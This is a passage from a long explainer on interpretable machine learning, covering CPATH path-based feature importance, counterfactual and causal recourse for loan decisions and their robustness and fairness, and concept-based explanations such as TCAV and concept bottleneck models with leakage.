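For both tests they generated artificial datasets in which two features affect the outcome and the rest are noise. In one version, called conditional dependency, the sign of feature 1 decides the outcome if feature 2 is positive, and otherwise a coin toss decides it. They trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, and compared each method's scores with the forest's Gini importance, which measures how well the splits on a feature separate the classes. The table gives mean correlations with Gini importance over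 50 simulations.

| Simulated data | CPATH | SHAP | LIME | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency, version 1 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.95 |
| Conditional dependency, version 2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Conditional independence | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

CPATH's lead over SHAP in the top row is small. The lowest correlations in the results are all multiples of 0.2, as rank correlations over four features would be. Swapping two neighbouring features in such a ranking lowers the correlation by exactly 0.2, so a difference of 0.04 would amount to about one extra swap in every five simulations. Plain permutation importance, which needs no paths, did at least as well as CPATH in every row.

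Gini importance is also a doubtful standard because it can be biased, as Pfeifer and colleagues acknowledge, and because it describes how the trees were built, not how the forest's predictions respond when a feature changes. This is partly why they ran the other test, which measures how many of the two relevant features each method finds. The methods tested include CPI (conditional predictive impact), which was designed for selecting features.

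| Simulated data | Noise features | Gini | CPATH | SHAP | LIME | CPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional dependency, version 1 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Conditional dependency, version 1 | 10 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Conditional independence | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Conditional independence | 10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

This is better evidence for CPATH, because the rule that generated the data determines which features are relevant. When the effect of one feature depended on another, CPATH found more of the relevant features than SHAP or LIME at every noise level. When the features were conditionally independent, CPATH had no advantage, and with ten noise features it found fewer of the relevant features than SHAP and LIME did.

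Pfeifer and colleagues conclude that SHAP is the better choice when features are correlated, but their evidence is mixed. SHAP agreed slightly more with Gini importance, while CPATH found more of the relevant features at four of the five noise levels. In any case, the experiment can't show how either method handles correlated features, such as income and savings, because they generated the "correlation" data by drawing every feature independently and setting the outcome to 1 when two of them were both positive.

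Such pairs are likely to cause trouble. Shuffling can give someone with an income of 20,000 the savings of someone who earns 300,000. The training data may contain no such case, so the model's prediction may be close to arbitrary, but CPATH counts it like any other. Shuffling each further feature on a path breaks more of the connections in the data. One remedy is to exchange incomes only among people with similar savings, though Koenig notes that methods based on this kind of conditional sampling pose a significant computational challenge. CPI uses artificial copies of the features that preserve their correlations. Pfeifer and colleagues call their permutations "conditional", but their published algorithm shuffles each feature without regard to the others.

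They also compared the methods on four standard datasets with two measures of explanation quality. Sensitivity is the correlation between the scores of removed features and the resulting change in the output. CPATH beat SHAP and LIME on this measure on two of the four datasets. Infidelity is the gap between the change predicted from the scores and the actual change. On this measure, CPATH did worse than SHAP and about as well as LIME.

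### Paths that follow what experts know

So far, any feature could follow any other in a path. If an expert supplies a knowledge graph, which links features with a known relationship, CPATH can take a random walk along those links instead.

Pfeifer and colleagues tested this on artificial networks in which a few nodes have many links. They chose two linked nodes, v₁ and v₂, and made the outcome more likely as 5v₁ + 3v₂ increased. With the graph, CPATH found the pair using relatively few short paths. Without it, CPATH needed paths about three times as long. But once the paths were long, the version without the graph did significantly better, because the guided walks kept returning to the same well-connected nodes, and shuffling a feature again adds nothing. The test also favours the knowledge graph, since the two relevant features were always neighbours. A graph that omitted the important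 link could make the search worse.

A graph can also distort the scores. Suppose an expert links income to savings and savings to missed payments, but not income to missed payments. A walk from income to missed payments must then pass through savings, and the stored path gives savings as much credit as missed payments, even if shuffling savings changed no decisions.

Something similar may have happened in the largest experiment, which used gene-expression data from 981 breast-cancer patients. A random forest separated the luminal A subtype from the others using 8,469 genes, with an AUC of 0.93 on held-out patients. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is guessing. CPATH took 10,000 walks of up to ten genes through a network of known protein interactions, and only 118 walks changed enough predictions to qualify.

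Those 118 paths can contain at most 1,180 genes, so at least 86% of the genes couldn't get a score. The three highest-ranked genes were LAT, RANBP1 and KDM5B. Individually, they predicted the subtype with AUCs of 0.49, 0.73 and 0.54, so the top gene did no better than chance. A gene can matter only in combination with others, and the AUCs rose to 0.78, 0.82 and 0.67 when the researchers added each gene's direct neighbours in the network. But adding genes often improves a prediction, and without a comparison with randomly chosen genes and their neighbours, it's hard to tell whether the genes CPATH ranked highest are especially informative. LAT may rank first only because it lies on paths between genes that matter.

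The researchers then restricted the search to RANBP1 and its four neighbours and no longer used the network. This time 864 of 1,000 paths qualified. The shortest ran through RANBP1, RCC1 and RAN and changed half of the predictions on average. Since the two classes are almost equal in size, this is about what one would expect if the predictions after shuffling were unrelated to the original ones.

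Discarding 9,882 of 10,000 walks is wasteful, and Pfeifer and colleagues describe a variant that could use them. It treats the features as states of a Markov decision process and each move to another feature as an action, with a reward that depends on how much the predictions change. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, updates its estimate of the value of each move after every walk, whether or not the walk qualifies. The variant then adds up these values to measure importance. The results were promising but sensitive to the algorithm's settings, and the researchers left a proper test for later work.

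### What does the graph show that a ranking doesn't?

Pfeifer and colleagues' main argument for CPATH is its graph, which they consider more intuitive than a list of scores because it shows which combinations of features change the model's output. They think it could also help reveal interactions, causal effects and biases. The journal version, *Explaining and visualizing black-box models through counterfactual paths* (2025), puts visualisation in its title. For ranking features alone, permutation importance is simpler and apparently just as accurate.

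Pfeifer and colleagues' best illustration is a random forest that predicts diabetes. Shuffling glucose first changed more than 20% of the predictions on average. Adding insulin and body mass raised this to as much as 30%. The highest figure, over 40%, came from shuffling pedigree (a score for family history), then glucose, body mass and age. They suggest that this combination might be a marker for a more detailed assessment of a patient's risk.

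A permutation-importance chart would not show that path. However, a larger share of changed predictions doesn't mean that the features work together, because shuffling more features usually changes more predictions. In the four-applicant example, shuffling income changes 25% of the decisions, shuffling missed payments the same way also changes 25%, and shuffling both changes 50%, although the lender's formula only adds the features up. To find an interaction, one would have to compare the combined effect with the effect expected from shuffling each feature separately. The arrows are also easy to misread, because their direction reflects the order in which CPATH happened to draw the features. Shuffling glucose and then age scrambles the data in the same way as shuffling them in the reverse order.

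Pfeifer and colleagues also fit a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend on which, to the presence or absence of each feature in the stored paths. In the diabetes data, glucose depended on several features, including age, triceps (a skinfold measurement) and insulin. When those features were in a path, the probability that glucose was also in it rose to as much as 0.72. In the breast-cancer data, a path that contained CD93 had a 0.74 probability of also containing its neighbour RANBP1. They write that such networks may help discover causal effects.

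The stopping rule can produce these dependencies by itself. Suppose that shuffling income alone, or missed payments alone, always changes enough of the lender's decisions, and that shuffling savings never does. Every search then stops at whichever of the first two it draws first, so each stored path contains exactly one of them. A Bayesian network would show a perfect dependence between income and missed payments, even if they were unrelated in both the data and the model. For diabetes, a path of weak features may qualify only if it also includes a strong one such as glucose, which would be enough to link glucose to age and triceps.

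In a doctoral thesis, Freiesleben asks whether explanation methods explain the model or the underlying phenomenon, and whether their explanations are associative or causal. CPATH's network shows which features tend to occur together in lists that change one model's predictions. This is an association within the model, so identifying the causes of diabetes would require separate evidence about patients.

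Pfeifer and colleagues tested the graph only on data, not on users, so whether people find it more intuitive is also unknown. Few people seem to have tried the software either, as the package's tracking page, Ecosyste.ms' *cpath*, lists 18 downloads of the Python version in a month. A user study would need to include other global formats, such as the rules that Gagliardi and colleagues derive from counterfactuals, because those rules give actual values. CPATH's graph has no values, so a reader can learn that income and missed payments matter to the lender but not whether more of either helps.

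Pfeifer and colleagues sketch an extension that would supply values for a single case. It would use the weighted graph to generate promising lists of features, then copy the values of those features from people in the training data and check whether the prediction changes. For the refused applicant and the list (savings, income), copying savings of 4,000 and an income of 50,000 from one of these people would give a score of 11. The result is an ordinary counterfactual, and the graph would only be used to choose which features to try first.

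## When does counterfactual advice mislead?

"With savings of 5,000, we would have approved you" is true of the lender's model. Whether it is good advice also depends on facts outside the model, such as what else changes in the applicant's life when they follow it and whether the lender still uses the same model when the applicant reapplies.

### When one change causes another

Wachter and colleagues' objective lets each feature change on its own, but people who earn more usually save more. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe someone with a salary of $75,000 and a bank balance of $25,000. The lender refuses because salary + 5 × balance is below $225,000. One ordinary counterfactual is a salary of $100,000 with the same balance. But if this person saves 30% of their salary, a raise to $85,000 is enough, because it also adds $3,000 to the balance.

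Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the cheapest action instead of the nearest altered case, an approach known as causal recourse. They work out the effects of each action with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which each variable depends on its causes and on a term for everything else about the person. For the loan, a single equation will do:

savings = 2 × income + u

As in the OrdCE example, each extra 10,000 of income adds 2,000 to savings. The calculation takes three steps:

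1. Find u from the applicant's current situation. Income is 4 and savings are 3, so u = 3 − 8 = −5.
2. Set income to a new value, say 4.5, and keep u the same.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on income. Savings become 9 − 5 = 4, and the score becomes 9 + 4 − 3 = 10.

A raise of 5,000 is enough, half of what the ordinary income counterfactual requires. The applicant ends up a distance of 0.75 from where they started on Wachter's scale, but only has to work for a distance of 0.5.

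Advice can also fail because of side effects. If the better-paid job is in another city and moving there costs 2,000 in savings, a raise of 10,000 leaves the score at 8. Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, changing the listed features produces the promised case only if those features don't affect any others. Savings affect nothing else in this example, so "save another 2,000" still works.

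On German credit data, an ordinary method's advice to a 32-year-old man was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused people, following the ordinary advice took 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. But Karimi and colleagues calculated these differences with the same causal model that produced the causal advice. They assumed the model's graph and fitted its equations by linear regression, and if the model is wrong, the calculated differences are wrong too.

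Such models are hard to obtain. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju, 2020) had none for two of its three real datasets. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, but also a later method that achieves it with high probability from the causal graph alone. The graph shows which features affect which others, but not by how much.

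The graph-only method relies on average effects among similar people. The average applicant has an income of 5 and savings of 4, so the average u is −6. If missed payments are unrelated to savings, the method predicts savings of only 3 at an income of 45,000 and advises a raise of 7,500, which is more than this applicant needs. Someone with the same income and payment record but savings of 1,000 would get the same advice and end up with a score of 9.

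Wachter and colleagues suggested a cruder remedy, varying income together with career to produce a realistic combination. Ignoring a helpful side effect is also safer than wrongly counting on it. An applicant who gets the 5,000 raise and spends all of it will reapply with a score of 9, which is too low, whereas a raise of 10,000 works whether or not they save any of it.

### When the model changes first

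A counterfactual usually lies just inside the approved region, so a small shift in the decision boundary can leave it outside. If the lender raises the threshold to 11 while the applicant is saving, 5,000 is no longer enough.

Rawal and colleagues computed counterfactuals for one model, trained a second model of the same type on different data, and counted how many of the counterfactuals became invalid, meaning that the second model did not give them the desired outcome. They used bail records from 1978 and then 1980, school results from Jordan and then Kuwait, and the original and then corrected versions of the German credit data. The table gives the percentage of invalid counterfactuals for Wachter's method.

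| Model | Bail, two years later | Schools, another country | Credit, corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98 | 66 | 4 |
| Random forest | 1 | 76 | 37 |
| Boosted trees | 0.5 | 57 | 24 |
| Support vector machine | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Small neural network | 91 | 50 | none found |
| Large neural network | 0.1 | 30 | 0 |

Poor model accuracy doesn't explain the failures, since both logistic regressions for bail were about 95% accurate and almost all the counterfactuals still failed. The school test covers only about 250 pupils and is harsher than ordinary retraining. Few lenders would replace their data with another country's, but a lender might well correct errors in its data. Causal recourse also gave advice that failed. On the credit data, 96% of its advice failed for the random forest, though none failed for logistic regression.

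Rawal and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that advice that requires smaller changes is more likely to fail. This is a drawback of the exact solvers that looked best earlier. An exact solver stops at the decision boundary, so any tightening there invalidates its advice, while a less precise search may overshoot and leave a margin by accident. A lender can add a margin deliberately by setting the solver's target score to 11 or 12 instead of 10.

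In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) compared six methods that aim for this kind of margin. They trained five neural networks on each of four datasets and made 200 altered versions of each network. The eight kinds of alteration included new random starting weights, resampled training data, a different architecture and small random changes to the trained weights. The results here are for HELOC, a dataset on home-equity credit.

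| Method | How it chooses a counterfactual | Still valid (%) | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | Trades off distance against the model's output | 52 | 0.44 |
| Nearest real case | Takes the closest approved person | 83 | 0.86 |
| APΔS | Tests candidates on copies of the network with slightly altered weights | 95 | 0.36 |
| BetaRCE | Tests candidates on 32 retrained networks | 98 | 0.92 |
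| RNCE | Proves validity for every small change to the weights | 99 | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | Moves towards an approved case where the output is stable | 100 | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | The same, with a higher standard of stability | 100 | 1.37 |

The most reliable methods require at least twice as much change as Wachter's. The loan applicant might have to save 4,000 instead of 2,000, and the extra saving brings no benefit if the lender never changes the model. Part of the gap arises because Wachter's search doesn't always find the nearest counterfactual. APΔS found closer counterfactuals than Wachter's method on all four datasets, and on three of them they were also more robust.

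On the breast-cancer data, however, only 11% of APΔS's counterfactuals stayed valid when the network was trained from new starting weights. APΔS's guarantee covers small changes to the weights, which altered only about 1% of predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered almost 5%. A lender should therefore choose a method according to how it updates its model, because advice that is "robust" to one kind of update may not stay valid under another.

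Even with the same data, several models can be about equally accurate and still give different advice. Suppose that 2.5 × income + 0.5 × savings − 3 × missed payments predicts repayment as well as the lender's formula does, with the same threshold. With savings of 5,000 the applicant would score 9.5 on this version, and they would need 6,000 to satisfy both. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for the closest counterfactual that every near-optimal model would approve. They approximate this set of models by an ellipsoid around the trained weights θ, and require

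θ·x − √(2ε × x·H⁻¹x) ≥ threshold

The first term is the current model's score for the altered case x. The second is the most that any model in the ellipsoid could lower that score. The tolerance ε sets how much worse a model may fit than the best one, and the matrix H measures how quickly the fit worsens as the weights change. The second term is therefore large when the score depends on weights that the data leave uncertain. The guarantee covers the models in the ellipsoid, not the true set of near-optimal models, and for neural networks it covers only changes to the last layer's weights.

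Even if the model never changes, it can still refuse someone who followed the advice, because their circumstances may have changed. If rising rent takes 1,000 from the applicant's savings in the year they put aside 2,000, they reapply with 4,000 instead of 5,000. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) prove that for any fixed safety margin, there is a trend that eventually makes it too small. Their method forecasts the person's possible circumstances at a chosen date and looks for an action that works across those forecasts. It needs a good model of how people's circumstances change, and in the synthetic tests they gave it the true causal equations.

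They reject the simpler remedy of recalculating the advice when the person reapplies, because the new steps take time too. The extra time is a serious problem for someone who has just spent three years on a degree, but a much smaller one for someone who needs to save another 1,000.

The lender could also bear the risk. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law treat a counterfactual as a promise the lender must honour even if the model has changed. This would protect applicants without asking them to save more than necessary, though lenders would probably want the promise to have an expiry date.

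### Who chooses the counterfactual?

The lender could truthfully tell the applicant to save another 2,000, to earn another 10,000, or to save another 1,000 and earn another 5,000. Barocas and colleagues argue that choosing among such options gives the lender a new kind of power over the applicant. They identify four assumptions that make the choice look more neutral than it is:

- A change in a feature corresponds to an action. "Earn more" could mean a new job, longer hours or waiting for a raise. If a lender also counts length of employment, a new job could lower the score even though the salary is higher. Waiting for a raise would increase both features, so a smaller raise would be enough.
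- The training data show how to compare features. One lender's data might equate a year of employment with $5,000 of income and another's with $10,000, but neither figure reflects how hard each change is for this applicant.
- The decision can be separated from the rest of the person's life. Advice to stay in a job is bad advice for someone who needs another employer's health insurance.
- The model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Monotonic means that moving a feature in the recommended direction never hurts. A model might favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more, so someone who overshoots would be worse off. Real loans also have interest rates, so "approved" covers many different outcomes.

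The lender could use this power for its own benefit, for example to charge a higher interest rate. If savings of 5,000 would get the applicant a loan at 12% and savings of 7,000 would get one at 8%, the lender could mention only the first. The statement would be correct, but the applicant might never learn that a cheaper loan was possible.

Even a well-intentioned lender would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to judge which change would suit them, and collecting that information would invade their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. They compare it with hiring a lawyer, who also receives private information but, unlike a lender, has a duty to act in the client's interest.

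Offering several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, gives the applicant back some of the choice. The drawback for the lender is that enough counterfactuals reveal the model. From "savings of 5,000" and "an income of 50,000", the applicant can work out that 10,000 of income counts as much as 2,000 of savings. If a friend with the same income and no missed payments learns that savings of 2,000 are enough, the two of them can work out that a missed payment cancels 3,000 of savings, and they then know everything that matters about the formula. A model with hundreds of features and interactions would take far more counterfactuals to reconstruct, so this drawback is smallest for the complex models that most need explaining.

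### Different advice for different groups

Auditors sometimes use counterfactuals to check whether one group has to do more than another to get approved. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, showed that a dishonest model owner can defeat this check. They trained models for which the advice looked as if it required about the same amount of change from both groups. After a tiny edit to the favoured group's records, the same search method found advice requiring changes 2 to 20 times smaller. The manipulation worked on loan and crime data without reducing accuracy, and it affected four search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE.

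All four methods can return a distant counterfactual when a much closer one exists, and tiny details of the input can determine which one they return. Slack and colleagues found that adding noise to the starting point, searching fewer features and using a simpler model all made the advice harder to manipulate.

An exact solver offers stronger protection because it finds the nearest approved case. Changing the record can't reduce the distance to the nearest approved case by more than the size of the change, so a tiny change can't make that distance 20 times shorter unless it was already very short. An auditor with full access to the model could use a solver to find the nearest approved case directly.

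Slack and colleagues call a model "recourse fair" if the average distance to a counterfactual is about the same for refused people in both groups. If refused women need an average change of 1.0 and refused men need 0.5, the gap is 0.5, and the auditor decides how large a gap to allow. The average leaves out people who have no counterfactual, and it doesn't reflect whether a group has one option or ten.

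Later measures cover some of what it misses. Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Recourse for All*, adapt two from earlier work on auditing. Equal effectiveness compares how well the advice works for each group, including what proportion of its members can get a better decision. Equal choice of recourse compares how many workable options each group has. They apply fairness at three levels:

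- Individual fairness means that similar people get similar advice.
- Group fairness means that protected groups, such as men and women, have equal opportunities for recourse.
- Hybrid fairness combines the two.

They then use reinforcement learning to generate counterfactuals that score well on these measures, proximity and plausibility. Individual fairness won't always be possible, because Fokkema and colleagues' theorem implies that for some models nearly identical people need opposite changes. Equalising the advice also doesn't change the model. If the nearest counterfactual is further away for women, a generator could close the gap by giving men advice that is harder to follow than necessary, which helps nobody and hides the disparity from an auditor.

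None of these measures protects against Slack and colleagues' attack if the auditor calculates them using a search whose results the model owner has learned to manipulate.

### Getting approved or becoming creditworthy

Advice can also work for the applicant but fail the lender, as with the 2,000 borrowed from a friend for a day. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which changes the outcome being predicted. In its example of a company screening applicants for a programming job, earning a master's degree is improvement because it makes an applicant a better programmer. Regular activity on the code-sharing site GitHub also predicts skill, but applicants can game this measure by using software to generate the activity.

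If many people follow advice to be more active on GitHub, the activity stops predicting skill and the retrained model may give it no weight. The company would then reject the people who followed its advice. Honest applicants can suffer too. Suppose so many people borrow money for a day to inflate their savings that the lender halves the weight on savings and changes nothing else in the formula. The loan applicant, who really has saved 5,000, now scores 7.5, lower than the 8 they started with.

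The robust methods described earlier treat model changes as independent of the advice. König and colleagues ask whether advice stays valid after people have acted on it and the lender has retrained the model. They prove that it does if knowing which advice a person followed adds no information about the outcome beyond the person's new features. Advice can fail this test when it changes features that are only effects of the outcome, as GitHub activity is an effect of skill, or when such features determine which advice a person gets.

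*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) proposes recommending only actions that improve the real outcome. Ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse look for the easiest way to change the model's decision, while ICR looks for the easiest action that is likely to change the outcome itself, such as whether a loan applicant can repay. If the lender's model is accurate, an applicant who follows this advice is also very likely to be approved. In König and colleagues' comparison, advice from the other two methods often became invalid after retraining the model, while ICR's advice stayed valid across a wide range of settings.

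ICR requires even more causal knowledge than ordinary causal recourse, because it depends on what causes repayment as well as how the features affect one another. One version needs only the causal graph, but it relies on the same rough averages as before. ICR is also of little use to someone the model has refused by mistake. They would have repaid anyway, so they have nothing to improve, and a plain counterfactual is more likely to get them the loan.

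Choosing the right features isn't always enough to prevent gaming, because an account balance is the same whether the applicant saved the money or borrowed it. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as one case of the gap between features and actions. A lender can sometimes narrow that gap by measuring the feature differently. If the lender used the average balance over six months instead of the balance on a single day, borrowing from a friend for a day would barely help, while an applicant who saved the money and kept it would still qualify.

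## How can an explanation be given in human concepts instead of input features?

The refused applicant can follow an explanation based on income, savings and missed payments because people already think in those terms. But many models take inputs that mean nothing individually. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and learning that the red value of one pixel added 0.002 to the score for "zebra" helps nobody. Explaining the loan decision would be just as hard if the lender's model took three years of bank transactions as input instead of three features.

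Software usually displays pixel attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels with the highest scores. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues note in *Explaining Explainability* (2024) that such a map shows where the model focused but not what it focused on. If the map highlights a zebra's flank, the model may have used the stripes, the colour or the outline. A concept such as "striped" lets a user ask whether the model used that property and whether the result would change without it.

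Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, tested how well people read saliency maps. They trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, some with a caption printed on them, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They tested each network on photos without captions to see whether it had relied on the image or the caption. Fifty people used saliency maps to rate how much the image and the caption mattered to two of the networks. They got the right answer 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

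### Concept activation vectors

Kim and colleagues' method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), works on a network that is already trained. It uses the network's activations, the numbers each layer computes and passes to the next.

1. The user collects photos that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random photos. For one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search were enough.
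2. The network processes both sets, and the user records the activations at one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped photos, is the concept activation vector (CAV).
4. For each zebra photo, the user computes the directional derivative, which is how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move slightly in the direction of the CAV.
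5. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra photos with a positive derivative.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, the CAV for stripes is (0.6, 0.8), and there are ten zebra photos. In the first photo, the zebra score rises by 1 per unit of the first activation and by 0.25 per unit of the second. The derivative is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.8. In the last photo the slopes are 0.5 and −0.75, which gives 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3. Say the ten derivatives are

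0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3

Eight of the ten values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if those eight values were all 0.001, because the score depends only on each value's sign.

Any set of photos produces a CAV, even if the photos have nothing in common, and it may get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore train the CAV many times, typically 500, against different random photos, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. Four runs for stripes might give 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.8, while a meaningless concept might give 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.5. In one layer of a real network, "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test. With 500 runs, even a small difference from 0.5 can pass, so a concept that passes has a consistent effect but not necessarily a large one.

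In the caption experiment, TCAV scores closely matched what the networks had relied on. Kim and colleagues didn't show the scores to the 50 participants, so we don't know whether people would have understood them better than the maps. In two widely used image networks, "red" mattered for fire engines and "striped" for zebras. "Female" also mattered for aprons, although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender.

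The most practical result came from a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and the model often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A doctor who saw this wanted to reduce the weight the model gives these aneurysms at grade 1, but TCAV offers no way to do that.

### A concept people recognise may not be one the model uses

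The directional derivative is supposed to filter out concepts that a network represents but doesn't use. This fails if the CAV for one concept also points towards another. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes, where the class "striped triangles" depended only on stripes and triangles. When any combination of colour and shape could occur, only those two concepts scored high across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" scored high as well.

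The network still recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it is unlikely to have used colour. But every red shape in these images was a triangle, so the network could have counted red as extra evidence without ever making a mistake. Showing it a red striped square would be a better test. Either way, the TCAV score can't separate the effect of red from the effect of triangles.

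The influence found for a concept also depends on the choice of layer. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at the next, although the classifiers could detect crosses at both with over 93% accuracy. For 14% of the pairs of concept and class on ImageNet, a large collection of photos, the influence at a quarter or more of the layers had the opposite direction to the influence at the rest. The same was true of 23% of the pairs on the artificial images.

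The choice of counterexamples also affects how accurate a concept classifier is. In a test on skin-cancer images, classifiers for medical concepts were 50–65% accurate when the counterexamples were random images, and 60–75% accurate when they were images in which an expert had marked the concept as absent. Classifiers for irrelevant properties, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80–90%. A CAV from a classifier that is barely better than guessing can't represent much of the medical concept.

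Nicolson and colleagues recommend that people using CAVs test several layers, check that related concepts have related vectors, and plot which parts of the image a vector depends on. These checks can expose a bad vector, but only changing the concept itself can show whether the result depends on that concept. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses that idea to judge the explanations language models give for their answers, comparing each concept's effect on the answer with how often the explanations mention that concept.

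Another response is to build a model that has to use the concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older design in which one part of a model predicts a list of concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the label from those concepts alone. For the lender with the bank transactions, the first part would estimate income, savings and missed payments, and the second would apply the usual formula to them. If the first part mistook a delayed refund for a missed payment, the lender could correct missed payments from 1 to 0, and the applicant's score would rise from 8 to 11, enough for approval.

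The design was tested on grading arthritis in knee X-rays, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs, and on identifying 200 bird species, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. Its two parts were trained in three ways.

| Training | What the second part learns from | Average error in knee grade (0–3) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The true concepts | 0.44 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | The finished first part's predictions | 0.42 | 24.3% |
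| Joint | The first part's predictions, while both parts train together | 0.42 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | No concepts | 0.44 | 17.5% |

Joint training minimises the label error plus λ times the concept error, so λ sets how closely the concepts have to match their human labels.

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on the X-rays and reduced it slightly on the birds. Correcting just two concepts per X-ray lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The corrections came from the dataset's own labels, though, and a radiologist using the system would sometimes correct a concept wrongly. Corrections also made one jointly trained model slightly worse. Its λ was so low that its "bone spurs" value no longer quite matched what a radiologist means by the term.

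A correction also provides a counterfactual explanation, such as "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow, it would not have predicted severe arthritis". Like Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals, this explanation describes only the model, so reducing a patient's swelling might lower the predicted severity without helping the joint.

### Leakage

A concept value can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the lender's network learns to output 1.3 instead of 1 for people who have missed one payment and also gamble. Anyone reading the 1.3 would take it for one missed payment, but the applicant loses an extra 0.9 points for gambling.

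*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark et al., 2021) describes a bottleneck model trained to tell odd from even handwritten digits using only two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on data that contained no 4s or 5s. Both concepts were false for every image, so the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The first part of the model had learned the concepts without any information about odd and even, so joint training did not cause this. The concept values were probabilities, and an image's probability of being a 4 depends on how much it resembles a 4. The second part used those small differences to infer which digit the image probably showed.

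Leakage matters most when someone wants to correct the model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. None of the concepts covers this, so the model may learn to encode it in the value for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase the information about spread.

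Concept accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models that were both about 99% accurate on the concepts and on the label. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model did as well as a predictor trained on the true concepts, while the other was 30 percentage points less accurate. A drop like this is clear evidence of leakage, but a leaky model can also pass this test.

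They therefore measure the leakage of each concept directly:

leakage = (information about the label in the predicted value − information about the label in the true value) / total information in the label

A negative result counts as zero. In the digit example, the label (odd or even) contains one bit of information, and the true concept values contain none of it. The two predicted values must together carry at least 0.11 bits about the label to allow 69% accuracy, and all of that information is leaked.

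*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a similar comparison. It trains one classifier on the true values of the concepts least related to the label and another on their predicted values. If the second classifier performs better, the predicted values contain information that the true values don't.

A model can have a low leakage score because it doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.05, and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers instead of a single number, scored 0.10. A third design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the label from the image without using the concepts.

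### What does it cost to prevent leakage?

Rounding each concept to yes or no before passing it to the second part of the model removes nearly all leakage, at least when there are few concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together still reveal a lot about an image. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared three models that round, called hard models, with three soft models that don't. The table shows the percentage of correct labels and, in the last column, the share of each concept's attribution that fell on the right part of the image.

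| Dataset | Ordinary network | Soft models | Hard models | Attribution in the right place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 73 | 70–74 | 72–73 | 26–40 |
| Pascal-Part | 89 | 80–83 | 52–70 | 6–7 |
| PartImageNet | 77 | 71–75 | 9–10 | 11–17 |

Rounding barely lowered accuracy on the birds. PartImageNet has only 40 concepts for 158 classes, and even a classifier given the true concepts was right only about 12% of the time. The soft models' 71–75% accuracy must therefore come mostly from information that the concept names don't describe, even though their concept predictions were 98–99% accurate.

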